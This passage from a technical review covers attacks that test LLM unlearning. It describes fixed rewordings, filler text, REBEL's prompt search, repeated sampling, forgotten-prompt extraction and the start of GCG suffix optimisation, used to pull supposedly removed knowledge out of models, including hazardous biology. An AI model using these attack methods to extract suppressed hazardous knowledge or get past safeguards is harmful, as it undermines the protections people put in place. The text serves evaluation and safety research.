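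$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y|x')\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x).$$

Each gradient is the direction of weight change that makes the answer more likely after that wording. If $x'$ is the training question itself, the product is a squared length, so the probability always falls. For any other wording, the result depends on how closely the two directions agree, which depends on how similarly the network processes the two prompts.

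Suppose the original model gives "Osterfell" a probability of 0.8 under three different wordings, and that unlearning lowers its log-probability by 4 for the wording in the forget set. The probability there drops to about 0.015. A second wording with a quarter of the overlap loses only 1, which leaves a probability of 0.29. A third with no overlap stays at 0.8. (The example assumes that the overlap stays constant during training, which it would not do exactly.)

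NPO's updates shrink once the model is unlikely to give the answer to the training question, even if it still gives the answer when the question is reworded. RMU can have a similar weakness, since the early layers may not scramble the activations of a prompt that differs enough from the forget set.

Several results fit this account. The most direct is Yang and Yeung's finding that models which passed on the trained phrasings could still give the facts when tested on new ones. Another comes from a method that Jin and colleagues call rejection tuning, which trains the model to say it doesn't know when asked about a person. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this lowered the score on plain questions from 76.4 to 13.4. The score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, because the model had learned to decline questions and these sentences were not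 phrased as questions.

The text used for unlearning also affects which prompts still work. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, ran gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 in several ways, including on descriptive passages about each person and on only the last token of the person's name. These two versions forgot about equally little, answering 66.5% and 66.7% of RWKU's plain questions correctly. Under RWKU's attack prompts, accuracy rose to 72.9% for the version trained on passages but fell to 58.6% for the version trained on the name. Most attack prompts contain the name and few read like an encyclopedia entry, which may explain the difference. Gradient ascent on Gemma 2 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, as did NPO on both models. RMU did not show this pattern. On Llama, its name-only version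 rose from 49.4% on plain questions to 64.5% under attack.

Yamashita and colleagues also looked inside models trained with gradient ascent until they gave no right answers, or as few as training could achieve. They took the activation at the end of a person's name, converted it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, and counted how many of the top 50 were words associated with that person. Gradient ascent barely changed this share, so the models still linked the name to related words even though they no longer produced the facts, as the suppression account would predict. Related words are much less specific than a birthplace, though, so this doesn't prove that some prompt would recover the facts.

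Researchers can only guess how far unlearning spreads and along which features of a prompt. Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the early layers of Llama 3 gave better forgetting than fine-tuning later ones. They suggest that this may twist the meanings of keywords related to the person, or that the early layers may store more of the facts. Prompts that avoid the keywords should work especially well if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is. The results on WMDP show that researchers are far from having a theory that predicts which rewordings will succeed.

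### Results on RWKU

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write the prompts from each person's Wikipedia page. They kept only the prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, then checked their format and type by hand. Each unlearned model had to forget one person, and the results are averages over 100 people. The score is ROUGE-L recall, which measures overlap with the reference answer as a percentage of that answer's length. The table gives the main results for full fine-tuning and for a method that changes no weights but instructs the model to behave as if it had never heard of the person.

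| Method | Llama 3 8B, plain questions | Llama 3 8B, attack prompts | Phi-3 Mini, plain questions | Phi-3 Mini, attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 77.7 | 47.4 | 55.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 38.5 | 41.6 | 19.1 | 29.9 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 | 16.9 | 27.3 |
| Rejection tuning | 13.4 | 22.8 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| Instruction only | 1.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 | 32.2 |

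The attack prompts clearly recovered some knowledge from the Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent. It scored 15 points higher on them than on plain questions, while the original model scored only about one point higher. For NPO and DPO, the difference was three to four points, small enough that plain questions already gave a reasonable estimate of what the models still knew.

With Phi-3, gradient ascent again left a gap, of 12 points. But the original Phi-3 already scored 8.4 points higher on the attack prompts than on plain questions, so only about 3.6 points of the gap appeared with unlearning. Jin and colleagues had selected the items with Llama 3, so the original Llama scored about the same on both sets. Phi-3 is smaller and had learned fewer of the answers, and hints and lists of options probably helped it more.

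On Llama 3, the most effective of the nine types were prefix injection, affirmative suffix, multiple choice and reverse query. This fits the reasoning above fairly well, since the first two steer the opening of the reply and the other two change what the model has to produce. Adding a role, a hint or a translation was less effective. The ranking is still a weak guide to how well each kind of attack works in general, partly because of the scoring. A multiple-choice prompt includes the right answer among its options, so a model without the knowledge can pick it by luck. Recall also ignores extra words, so a model that repeated all the options would get full marks.

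The labels are not always reliable either. Jin and colleagues published sample items all meant to test knowledge of Stephen King. One marked as prefix injection names two films and asks who wrote them, which makes it a reverse query with a remark in front. In another, marked as role-play, the user claims to be a horror enthusiast but the model is given no role. The answer to both the affirmative suffix and reverse query samples is William Golding, who wrote *Lord of the Flies*. A model told to forget King should still be able to name him, yet a correct answer would count as a failure to forget. A tester who wants results by type should read the items first and reassign or drop the faulty ones.

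These prompts are still in use. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) used them to test PURGE, which trains a model by reinforcement learning. For each person, GPT-4 lists 50 revealing names and terms, and the model earns a reward for every reply that contains none of them. The results below are for Phi-3 Mini, converted to the same 0–100 scale.

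| Method | Plain questions | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.3 | 60.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 48.8 | 58.4 |
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.0 |
| Rejection tuning | 47.9 | 55.6 |
| Instruction only | 51.4 | 48.4 |
| PURGE | 42.2 | 48.1 |
| NPO | 25.7 | 36.9 |

Zaradoukas and colleagues describe PURGE as robust against eight of the nine attack types because it scored below the original model on those eight, which is a low bar. Averaged over all the attack prompts, PURGE kept 80% of the original model's score, and NPO reduced the score considerably more. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding a model for avoiding certain words cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or merely hard to retrieve.

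The two sets of Phi-3 results also differ on the older methods. Under attack, gradient ascent scored 26.3 in Jin and colleagues' tests and 58.4 in the later tests by Zaradoukas and colleagues, barely below the original model. The later tests ran the older methods with default settings. Whatever caused the difference, a score on these prompts applies only to the training run tested, so a tester cannot assume that another model unlearned with gradient ascent would score the same.

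### Rewording the WMDP questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU (a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss) on Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. They reworded the multiple-choice questions in simple ways, such as writing them as poems, removing the technical terms, or translating them into other languages. They also placed five solved questions from another subject, such as law or physics, before the real one. The model had to write out its choice, and a reply without one counted as wrong.

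Doshi and Stickland's most striking figure is a 1,750% rise in accuracy. The Llama model that had unlearned cybersecurity with LLMU went from 1.0% correct to 17.8% when the questions were in Farsi, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions each model answered. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions the model answered. The table compares the plain wording with the most successful rewording for each model.

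| Model and subject | Overall accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 10.8% → 21.3% | 37% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% |

In all four cases, most or all of the increase comes from the model answering more questions. This was likely given how Doshi and Stickland prepared their models. For most models, they searched for a version that scored below 20% on the plain questions, and a model can hardly score that far below chance unless it often fails to answer.

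The biology result for LLMU is still good evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. In Hindi, that model answered about three-quarters of the questions and got nearly half of those right, roughly twice the rate of guessing. Rewording led the RMU versions to answer more questions, but 30% to 32% of their answers were right, only a little above chance.

Doshi and Stickland also fine-tuned their models on ordinary web text, and accuracy returned almost to its original level. They concluded that unlearning makes a model withhold answers to harmful questions but leaves the information in place. The fine-tuning result is evidence that the information remains under both LLMU and RMU, but the prompts alone are much stronger evidence of this for LLMU than for RMU.

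*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang and colleagues, 2025) extends these tests to eight unlearning methods and also scores malformed replies. Its rewordings include poems, conversations, translations and questions with the technical terms replaced by variables. Three further versions leave the question unchanged and put meaningless filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before it.

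A Zephyr model unlearned with ELM scored about 30% on the plain biology questions and 57.3% when the Hindi filler came before them. The original model scored 66.5%, so the filler, which contained no biology, restored about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. When the same model was unlearned with RMU instead, the filler raised its score only from 30.2% to 30.7%.

The table shows all eight methods on Llama 3 8B, scored by the highest letter probability. The last column is the score on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU.

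| Method | Plain questions | Hindi filler | Best of ten rewordings | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| PB&J (projects activations) | 32.3% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Representation rerouting (redirects activations on harmful text) | 32.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training (adds disturbances to activations) | 30.0% | 27.7% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
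| TAR (trains against later tampering) | 27.1% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss) | 27.4% | 24.8% | 28.8% | 45.6% |
| RepNoise (turns activations on harmful text into noise) | 25.3% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 37.2% |

Apart from ELM, no method gained more than four points from its best rewording, and picking the best of ten overstates even those gains. Some of the resistant models had also lost general ability. RepNoise scored at chance on biology under every prompt, but it also did far worse than the others on general knowledge. A model that has lost much of its general ability will fail the attack questions whether or not its hazardous knowledge was removed. Jang and colleagues say that this loss affected TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and the adversarially trained RMU, but that plain RMU kept its abilities. With 100 questions, the three-point difference between the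 two versions of RMU is too small to support that distinction.

Hindi filler also raised the scores of ELM versions of Mistral and two kinds of Llama 3 to between 47% and 59%. It is much less clear why the filler works. English and Latin filler lifted the Zephyr version to 39%, so any text before the question seems to help somewhat. Translating the question itself into Hindi left the score at 28%. If only distance from the English training text mattered, the translated question should have worked at least as well as an English question with Hindi before it. Perhaps the translation did escape the unlearning but these models cannot answer biology questions well in Hindi. The original model's score on the translated questions would help settle this. Jang and colleagues speculate that the way Hindi text breaks up into tokens disrupts whatever ELM learned to suppress.

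### Written answers, letter probabilities and probes

Jang and colleagues checked whether their models encoded answers that did not appear in the written output. They compared the written answers with the probabilities of the four answer letters and with the results of linear probes at each layer.

Written answers and letter probabilities agreed closely. With Hindi filler, the ELM model scored 57.3% on written answers and 57.1% by letter probability. For the RMU model on Zephyr, the letter it gave the highest probability on the plain questions beat chance only where the model wrote a proper letter. Where the reply was malformed, that letter was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The letter probabilities therefore revealed no hidden answers behind the malformed replies. RMU may have failed to scramble some of the questions, so that the model could both follow the format and use some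 of what it knew.

The probes recovered nothing useful from the RMU model, with or without the filler. In the ELM model, adding the filler raised the accuracy of both the probes and the written answers. A probe can only read what the model computes in response to a given prompt, and ELM seems to stop the model from computing the answer when the question appears without filler. Someone using probes to certify removal could therefore have concluded that the knowledge was gone if they had tested only the plain questions.

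Jang and colleagues also tried five solved examples, which did not help, although Doshi and Stickland had found solved examples to be among the most effective prompts. Two differences may explain this. Doshi and Stickland counted malformed replies as wrong, and solved examples show a model how to format its answer. They also took their examples from unrelated school and university subjects, whereas Jang and colleagues used other WMDP biology questions, which may have triggered the unlearning again.

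### Which methods fixed prompts can expose

Fixed prompts are good at exposing unlearning that depends on how a question is asked. They exposed it in rejection tuning and gradient ascent on Llama 3, LLMU on biology, and ELM on every model tested. Such results are hard to dispute if the prompt doesn't contain the answer, as with Hindi filler text, which can't supply knowledge of biology.

However, the set has to include a prompt that works. If Jang and colleagues had tried only poems, conversations, translations and simpler vocabulary on the Zephyr version of ELM, the highest score would have been about 33%, and ELM would have looked as robust as RMU. RWKU's nine types do not include filler text. A developer can also train a model on a published list of prompts, and a good score on that list then means very little.

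By contrast, rewording the prompts recovers little from a model unlearned with RMU, even though fine-tuning has shown that the biology is still in its weights. A fixed set of prompts therefore cannot distinguish this model from one that never learned the subject.

The instruction-only method is a clearer example. On Llama 3, it scored 10.3 under RWKU's attack prompts, lower than any method that Jin and colleagues trained. Ranking methods by attack score would therefore put it first, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged and so removes no knowledge. On Phi-3, which follows instructions less well, the same instruction had much less effect.

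Translation is perhaps the clearest case of a fixed prompt that makes forgetting look more complete than it is. When Gupta and colleagues asked their unlearned models the TOFU questions about two authors in seven languages other than English, only 2.95% of the replies leaked, which on its own would suggest almost complete forgetting. But role-play, authority and other prompts refined by a second language model succeeded more than 70% of the time on the same two authors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the refined prompts got repeated attempts and the translations did not. The original model had also learned about these authors entirely in English, so it may never have been able to say much about them in Hindi or Japanese.

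## Attack prompts refined by another language model

A fixed list of prompts contains only the rewordings its author thought of. A second language model can write thousands more, and a program can measure how close the response to each one comes to the forgotten answer and build on the best prompts. *Alpaca against Vicuna* (2024) tried optimised prompts on the Llama model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Across 300 passages from the novels, the model's completions overlapped with the original text by 23.6% with the optimised prompts, compared with 10.2% when the prompt was the text that came before the passage.

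### How REBEL searches for a prompt

REBEL, by Rybak and colleagues, is an evolutionary search. It varies a set of candidate prompts, keeps the best and varies those again. It uses three language models: the unlearned model under attack, an attacking model that writes prompts, and a judge. For each forgotten question, it follows these steps:

1. The program sends the plain question to the unlearned model. If the judge decides that the reply reveals the answer, the search ends there.
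2. Otherwise, the attacking model writes many variations of the question.
3. The unlearned model replies to each variation, and the judge scores every reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the answer it reveals. A full leak ends the search.
4. If there is no full leak, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and the attacking model varies each of them. The search returns to step 3, for up to five rounds.

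The attacking model's instructions depend on the prompt's score. The model is told to try something completely different if the score is below 0.3, to keep the idea and rephrase it if the score is middling, and to polish the wording if the score is above 0.8.

Partial scores distinguish this method from random guessing. Suppose the reference answer is that Maren Tollefsby was born in Osterfell, a fishing town. When asked directly, the unlearned model answers Brannholt and scores 0. One variation asks what she could see from her childhood window, and the model describes a harbour full of fishing boats. The judge scores this reply 0.4 because it contains part of the answer. The attacking model then keeps the window scenario and asks which port's name is painted on the boats. The search ends if the unlearned model replies "Osterfell".

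The attacking model is given the hidden answer, so its instructions forbid putting that answer in the prompt, but its prompts sometimes include it anyway. In one published search, the question was where an invented author grew up and how this might have influenced her writing. The unlearned model correctly named Karachi in reply to the plain question. The judge scored this reply only 0.20, apparently because the reference answer also mentions landscape and geology, so the search continued. The next two prompts both named Karachi, and the reply to the second scored 0.95. That second prompt counts as the successful attack even though it supplied the city, which the model had already named without help.

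A filter that rejects prompts containing words from the answer would catch this case but miss subtler hints. For example, with an author who writes *Star Wars* fiction, the plain question is about his genre, while the successful prompt is about what "universe" his writing belongs to.

### Asking the same question many times

REBEL may send a model thousands of prompts about one fact, so some of its successes could come from the number of tries. Testing this requires asking the plain question many times as well.

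Most unlearning benchmarks score a single reply produced by greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Chat services usually sample instead, choosing each token at random according to its probability, so some replies can contain a fact that greedy decoding never produces.

Suppose an unlearned model has written "Maren Tollefsby was born in", and the correct town is Osterfell. The model gives the next token "Brannholt" a probability of 0.92 and "Oster" 0.05, with other towns sharing the rest. If it picks "Oster", it completes the name correctly with probability 0.8. Greedy decoding always gives Brannholt, but a sampled reply has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 chance of naming Osterfell. Over 50 independent replies, the chance that at least one names Osterfell is $1-(1-0.04)^{50}$, or 87%.

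Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose leak@k measure estimates this chance, found the same pattern of an unlikely first token followed by a likely completion in a model that had unlearned news articles. The unlearned fact was the price of a driving test, £45.50. The model gave the digit 4 an average probability of 0.18 after the pound sign, then gave the 5 an average probability of 0.64 after the 4. These averages come from only two leaking replies.

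The average leak rate over single replies can hide how much an attacker gains by asking the same question repeatedly. On TOFU's 10% split, a model unlearned with NPO leaked on 19.0% of the questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled replies. These averages are close because two changes nearly cancel out. With sampling, the questions that had been safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of replies, while the questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. An attacker who can ask again needs only one leaked reply, provided there is some way to recognise it, so sampling puts the previously safe questions at risk too.

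Sampling also produces more lucky guesses. The retain-only model, which had never seen these authors, scored 8.3% with greedy decoding and 16.8% with sampling, so NPO's lead over it shrank from about 11 points to 4. With a single reply, greedy decoding separated the two models better, though it missed much of what could be recovered from the NPO model.

The number of replies per question can change which method looks better. LoUK, another unlearning method, leaked in 4.9% of single replies and BLUR-NPO in 10.9%. With 128 replies per question, LoUK leaked on 60.2% of questions and BLUR-NPO on 55.2%.

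The sampling settings matter too, especially top-p, which restricts the choice to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the model in the example above could only say Brannholt, however often someone asked. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that raising top-p on TOFU increased leakage even at a low temperature (the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens). Raising the temperature did very little while top-p stayed low. To find out what users could extract, a tester should copy the settings of the deployed service, or sample from all tokens if users can change those settings.

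### What refining the prompt adds

Rybak and colleagues compared REBEL with sampling up to 1,000 replies per question without refining the prompt. They attacked one-billion-parameter Llama models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors. The table shows the percentage of the 400 questions on which the judge found at least one leak.

| Method | Plain question | Any of 1,000 replies | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
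| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO (trains towards an invented alternative answer) | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| IdkDPO (DPO towards "I don't know") | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| IdkNLL (ordinary training on "I don't know") | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

REBEL found more leaks than repeated sampling in every model, but it could also send up to 4,220 prompts, about four times as many. Going from 500 to 1,000 samples had added 4 percentage points for SimNPO and half a point for RMU. If each further doubling added the same amount, about 4,000 samples would bring SimNPO to roughly 53% and RMU to roughly 3%. On that crude estimate, extra tries could account for half of REBEL's advantage on SimNPO but almost none of it on RMU, where the gain must have come from the change of wording.

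The RMU model's replies suggest why. It answered a plain question about one author with meaningless capital letters, and sampling again would mostly produce more of them. When the prompt asked about a fictional diary entry instead, the model wrote fluently and included the forgotten fact. RMU scrambles activations on text resembling the forget set, and the diary prompt may have been different enough to avoid this.

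That example is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it looks, because a model that had never read about the author might well have guessed the answer. The forgotten fact was that he identifies as LGBTQ+, and the prompt mentioned his identity and the challenges he faces in his community. In another example, REBEL got the GradDiff model to say that the novels of an author named Rajeev Majumdar have a South Asian setting, which his name suggests.

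Rybak and colleagues report no attack on a retain-only model, so the share of such guesses is unknown. The GradDiff score is a partial substitute. The same attack and judge found leaks on only 8% of questions there, so hints and luck seem unlikely to explain most of the 60% for SimNPO. But the GradDiff model answered a plain question with only line breaks and quotation marks, so it may have been too damaged to make good guesses.

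It's also unclear how much the later rounds of refinement contribute. In preliminary tests on a SimNPO model, a wide search with few rounds recovered 47.5% of answers, and a narrower search with many rounds recovered 51.0%. Most successes came early. Rybak and colleagues also report that the cumulative number of high-scoring prompts grew from round to round, but a cumulative count can't fall. Much of REBEL's strength probably comes from the variety of its first prompts.

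### Whether ordinary forgetting scores predict recovery

Rybak and colleagues conclude that standard forgetting scores poorly predict what an attack will recover. Their main evidence is a comparison of NPO with SimNPO. On TOFU, SimNPO scored at least as well as NPO on every standard measure of forgetting, yet REBEL recovered far more from it than from NPO. On WMDP, NPO leaked more.

The table below lists two of these measures alongside the attack results for the five methods that have both. The first is one minus the ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer, and the second is one minus the average probability of that answer. Higher values are supposed to mean better forgetting.

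| Method | 1 − overlap | 1 − probability | REBEL's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 0.98 | 0.45 | 22.00% |
| IdkDPO | 0.87 | 1.00 | 22.00% |
| AltPO | 0.66 | 0.93 | 30.00% |
| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.94 | 60.00% |
| NPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 36.25% |

The probability score indeed didn't predict the attack's success. IdkNLL still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.55 and IdkDPO gave them almost none, yet the attack succeeded equally often on both. Overlap is a better predictor than Rybak and colleagues' conclusion implies, since it ranks all the methods correctly except NPO. But it doesn't predict the size of the leak, as AltPO and SimNPO differ by 0.01 in overlap and by 30 percentage points under attack. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but good ordinary scores are clearly not a reason to skip the attack.

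*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of attack, Targeted Active Search. REBEL starts with the forgotten question and its answer, but Targeted Active Search starts with neither and looks for the forgotten questions, which can themselves be sensitive. For example, if a medical assistant refuses to discuss one patient's HIV treatment but answers similar questions about other people, the refusal alone suggests that the patient has HIV.

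The attacker starts with questions the model should still be able to answer. A program turns them into templates, such as "Where was [name] born?", and collects the names. It then tries combinations of names and templates, scores each reply by how much it resembles a refusal, and uses more of its queries on the names and templates that look promising. The TOFU benchmark has about 804,000 such combinations. With 5,000 queries, the search identified the single forgotten author in every run and reconstructed 87% of the forgotten questions on average. About four in ten of the questions it proposed were not in the forget set.

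The attack's success depended little on how well the model suppressed the forgotten answers. On PISTOL, a benchmark about relations between pairs of entities, the NPO models' replies had no overlap with the forgotten answers, yet the search reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions. The attack depends on the forgotten name also appearing in the retained questions, and on a visible difference between how the model responds to forgotten and ordinary questions. A model that gave plausible false answers would be harder to search this way.

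### Eight kinds of attack on four methods

Gupta and colleagues ran their REBEL-style attack on three-billion-parameter Llama models that had each unlearned the same two TOFU authors, who are covered by 40 questions. One eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and revised the prompts, and another, fine-tuned on TOFU, judged the replies. The search began from eight kinds of prompt. Role-play prompts give the model an unrestricted persona, authority prompts attribute the request to a serious purpose such as research, and system-injection prompts imitate an instruction from the operator. Completion prompts present the question as part of a text to be continued. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

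| Starting prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| System injection | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Direct | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
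| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The model averaged 87.5% before unlearning. The four unlearned models averaged 86.6% under authority and system-injection prompts, so by this measure unlearning gave almost no protection against these prompts.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from 40 questions. At that sample size, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The labels describe only where the search began. One prompt that Gupta and colleagues publish under "multiple choice" contains no options and asks for a neutral summary of possible answers, and one under "structured reasoning" asks for a summary of key points. The lower figure for multiple choice therefore doesn't show that real multiple-choice questions are a weak attack, and on RWKU they were among the strongest.

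Some of the published replies are strong evidence that knowledge survived, because they contain details a model would be unlikely to guess. Models reproduced, almost word for word, a sentence about how an author's artist father and sociologist mother had shaped his style, and another model named the Prix Goncourt as an author's award. Other successes are less convincing. The main example for SimNPO is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name because "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti".

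The person who checked ten of the replies for Gupta and colleagues did not see the judge's scores, and disagreed with the judge on three. In the first, a SimNPO model called an author's parents an architect and a journalist, while the reference answer says a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this reply 0.739. Its sentence structure matched the reference answer's, and across all 1,280 replies the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with word overlap. Gupta and colleagues take this correlation as support for the judge, but it could equally mean that the judge, like word overlap, gives high scores to replies that match the reference's wording but get the fact wrong. In the second disagreement, a wrong genre scored 0.213, just over the threshold of 0.2. In the third, a correct answer scored 0.190 and didn't count.

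The person considered four of the ten replies harmless, but the judge had flagged two of them. If the judge flagged half of all harmless replies, a model that knew nothing about the authors would have an attack success rate of 50%. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten cases for variety, so the cases can't establish the real error rate, but they do show why a comparison model is needed.

The study has no such comparison, and it doesn't use the same judge to score answers to unmodified questions. The results therefore can't show how much more the attack recovers than simply asking, or how much of the 73–84% is surviving knowledge. They do show that a model with high forget quality can still recall some sentences word for word.

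Question by question, leakage correlated weakly or not at all between unlearning methods, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.29. This is evidence against the high rates coming mostly from questions that any model could guess, since those questions should leak under every method. However, random errors by the judge would also lower the correlations.

Scoring also makes it harder to compare refined prompts with translated questions, which leaked only 2.95% of the time. For the translated questions, Gupta and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that counted a leak when ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. Leakage was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with almost identical rates for all four methods. A correct reply in Japanese shares hardly any words with an English reference answer, so the rule won't count it as a leak unless the scorer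 translates one of them first. A fair comparison would apply the same judge to translations of the replies.

### Why RMU scored 16.5% in one study and 84.3% in the other

Two studies that used the TOFU benchmark and similar attacks ranked RMU differently. Rybak and colleagues found it the second most resistant of seven unlearning methods, while Gupta and colleagues found it the least resistant of four.

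| | Rybak and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Llama model | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Authors to forget | 20 | 2 |
| What counts as a leak | Nearly the whole answer | Any score above 0.2 |
| What the percentage measures | Questions with at least one successful prompt | Replies, one for each question and kind of attack |
| Example of a failed reply from RMU | Meaningless letters | Fluent false statements |
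| RMU's attack success rate | 16.5% | 84.3% |

The difference in units makes the gap more surprising, because Rybak and colleagues count a question against the model if any of thousands of prompts succeeds, which should push their figure up. The other differences must explain the gap.

The threshold probably accounts for much of this. Rybak and colleagues' judge requires a person's full name, the exact word for a one-word answer, and the exact phrase or a very close paraphrase for anything longer. Three of the ten replies in Gupta and colleagues' check came from RMU, with scores of 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214. The last two counted as leaks because they scored above 0.2. One gave the wrong genre, and the other was a general remark about identity and inclusion that a model could have written from the question alone. Neither would have come close to counting as a leak in Rybak and colleagues' test.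 Three replies are too few to show how common such cases were, but if many RMU replies scored just above 0.2, raising the threshold modestly would sharply lower its leak rate.

The two models also differ, though both are called RMU. How strongly the method acts depends on its settings, including the layer it targets and how far it pushes the activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a third RMU model, also a one-billion-parameter Llama trained to forget 20 authors. Under greedy decoding, it leaked on 31.5% of the plain questions, close to the original model's 34.3% and far from the retain-only model's 8.3%, so it had hardly forgotten anything. Rybak and colleagues' version leaked on 0.25% of plain questions and could produce gibberish when asked about a forgotten author.

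The 16.5% and 84.3% figures each describe one trained model under one scoring rule, so neither measures RMU in general. Publishing every judge score, rather than only the share above a threshold, would let readers apply the same rule to both studies.

### Questions built from step-by-step reasoning

*Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) breaks a forgotten subject into many smaller facts, whereas REBEL varies one question at a time. A support model that retains the removed knowledge answers a question about the subject step by step. The attack, called Sleek, turns each fact in that explanation into new questions for the unlearned model. People remove unsuitable questions, and the rest become starting points for another round. The reasoning in the attack's name refers to the support model's explanation, and the unlearned model only has to answer the resulting questions.

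Unlearning that covers the obvious questions about a subject may leave such smaller facts untouched. Sinha and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on Llama and Mistral models. In their main result, 62.5% of the attack prompts retrieved forgotten facts from a Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter. When they applied the same procedure to knowledge the model should have kept, 50% of the prompts exposed facts it had wrongly suppressed.

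The 62.5% is a share of prompts that the attackers generated and selected, so it doesn't measure how many of the forgotten facts the model still knew. Some of the questions also contain the answer. The procedure can turn a sentence saying that Minerva McGonagall taught Harry Potter Transfiguration into a question asking who taught him the subject, but also into one asking whether McGonagall did. A model could answer "yes" to the second without knowing anything about the books. Sinha and colleagues score direct and indirect questions by looking for keywords in the reply, and a reply that only repeats the question can contain them. Open questions, like the first one, are the useful part of this attack, and a tester should report their results separately.

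An attacker can also spread a request over several turns of conversation. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), such attacks usually recovered less of the hazardous knowledge than a search using the model's gradients did.

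## How Greedy Coordinate Gradient finds a suffix

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to build a string of tokens that makes a chosen output more likely when the string follows the question. The string is usually gibberish, unlike fixed prompts and prompts written by a second model, which are readable text. Zou, Wang and colleagues developed GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's weights, but a string found on one model sometimes works on another.

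### Why a prompt cannot simply follow the gradient

Gradients are easy to use in training because weights can change by tiny amounts, but tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and can only be swapped for other tokens. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the gradient shows how to shift that embedding to make the chosen output more likely. But the shifted embedding almost never belongs to a real token, so nobody can type it, and rounding it to the nearest real token can undo the whole improvement.

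Trying every suffix is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. There are about 640,000 ways to change just one token of an existing suffix, and the model would have to run once to test each of them.

Some earlier methods optimised continuous values and converted them into tokens. Zou and colleagues tested whether two of these, PEZ and GBDA, could make a model output a given text word for word, and neither ever succeeded. A newer method of this kind, described by Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, has done better. It starts with a blend of tokens at each position and gradually forces every blend towards a single token. It took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and had a higher success rate, though Cakar and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

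An attacker with the weights could also bypass tokens and feed altered embeddings into the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that this attack is powerful enough to produce knowledge the model never had.

### The loss and the search

Let $x$ be the question, $s$ the suffix and $y$ the target, meaning the output that the attacker wants, with $H$ tokens. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

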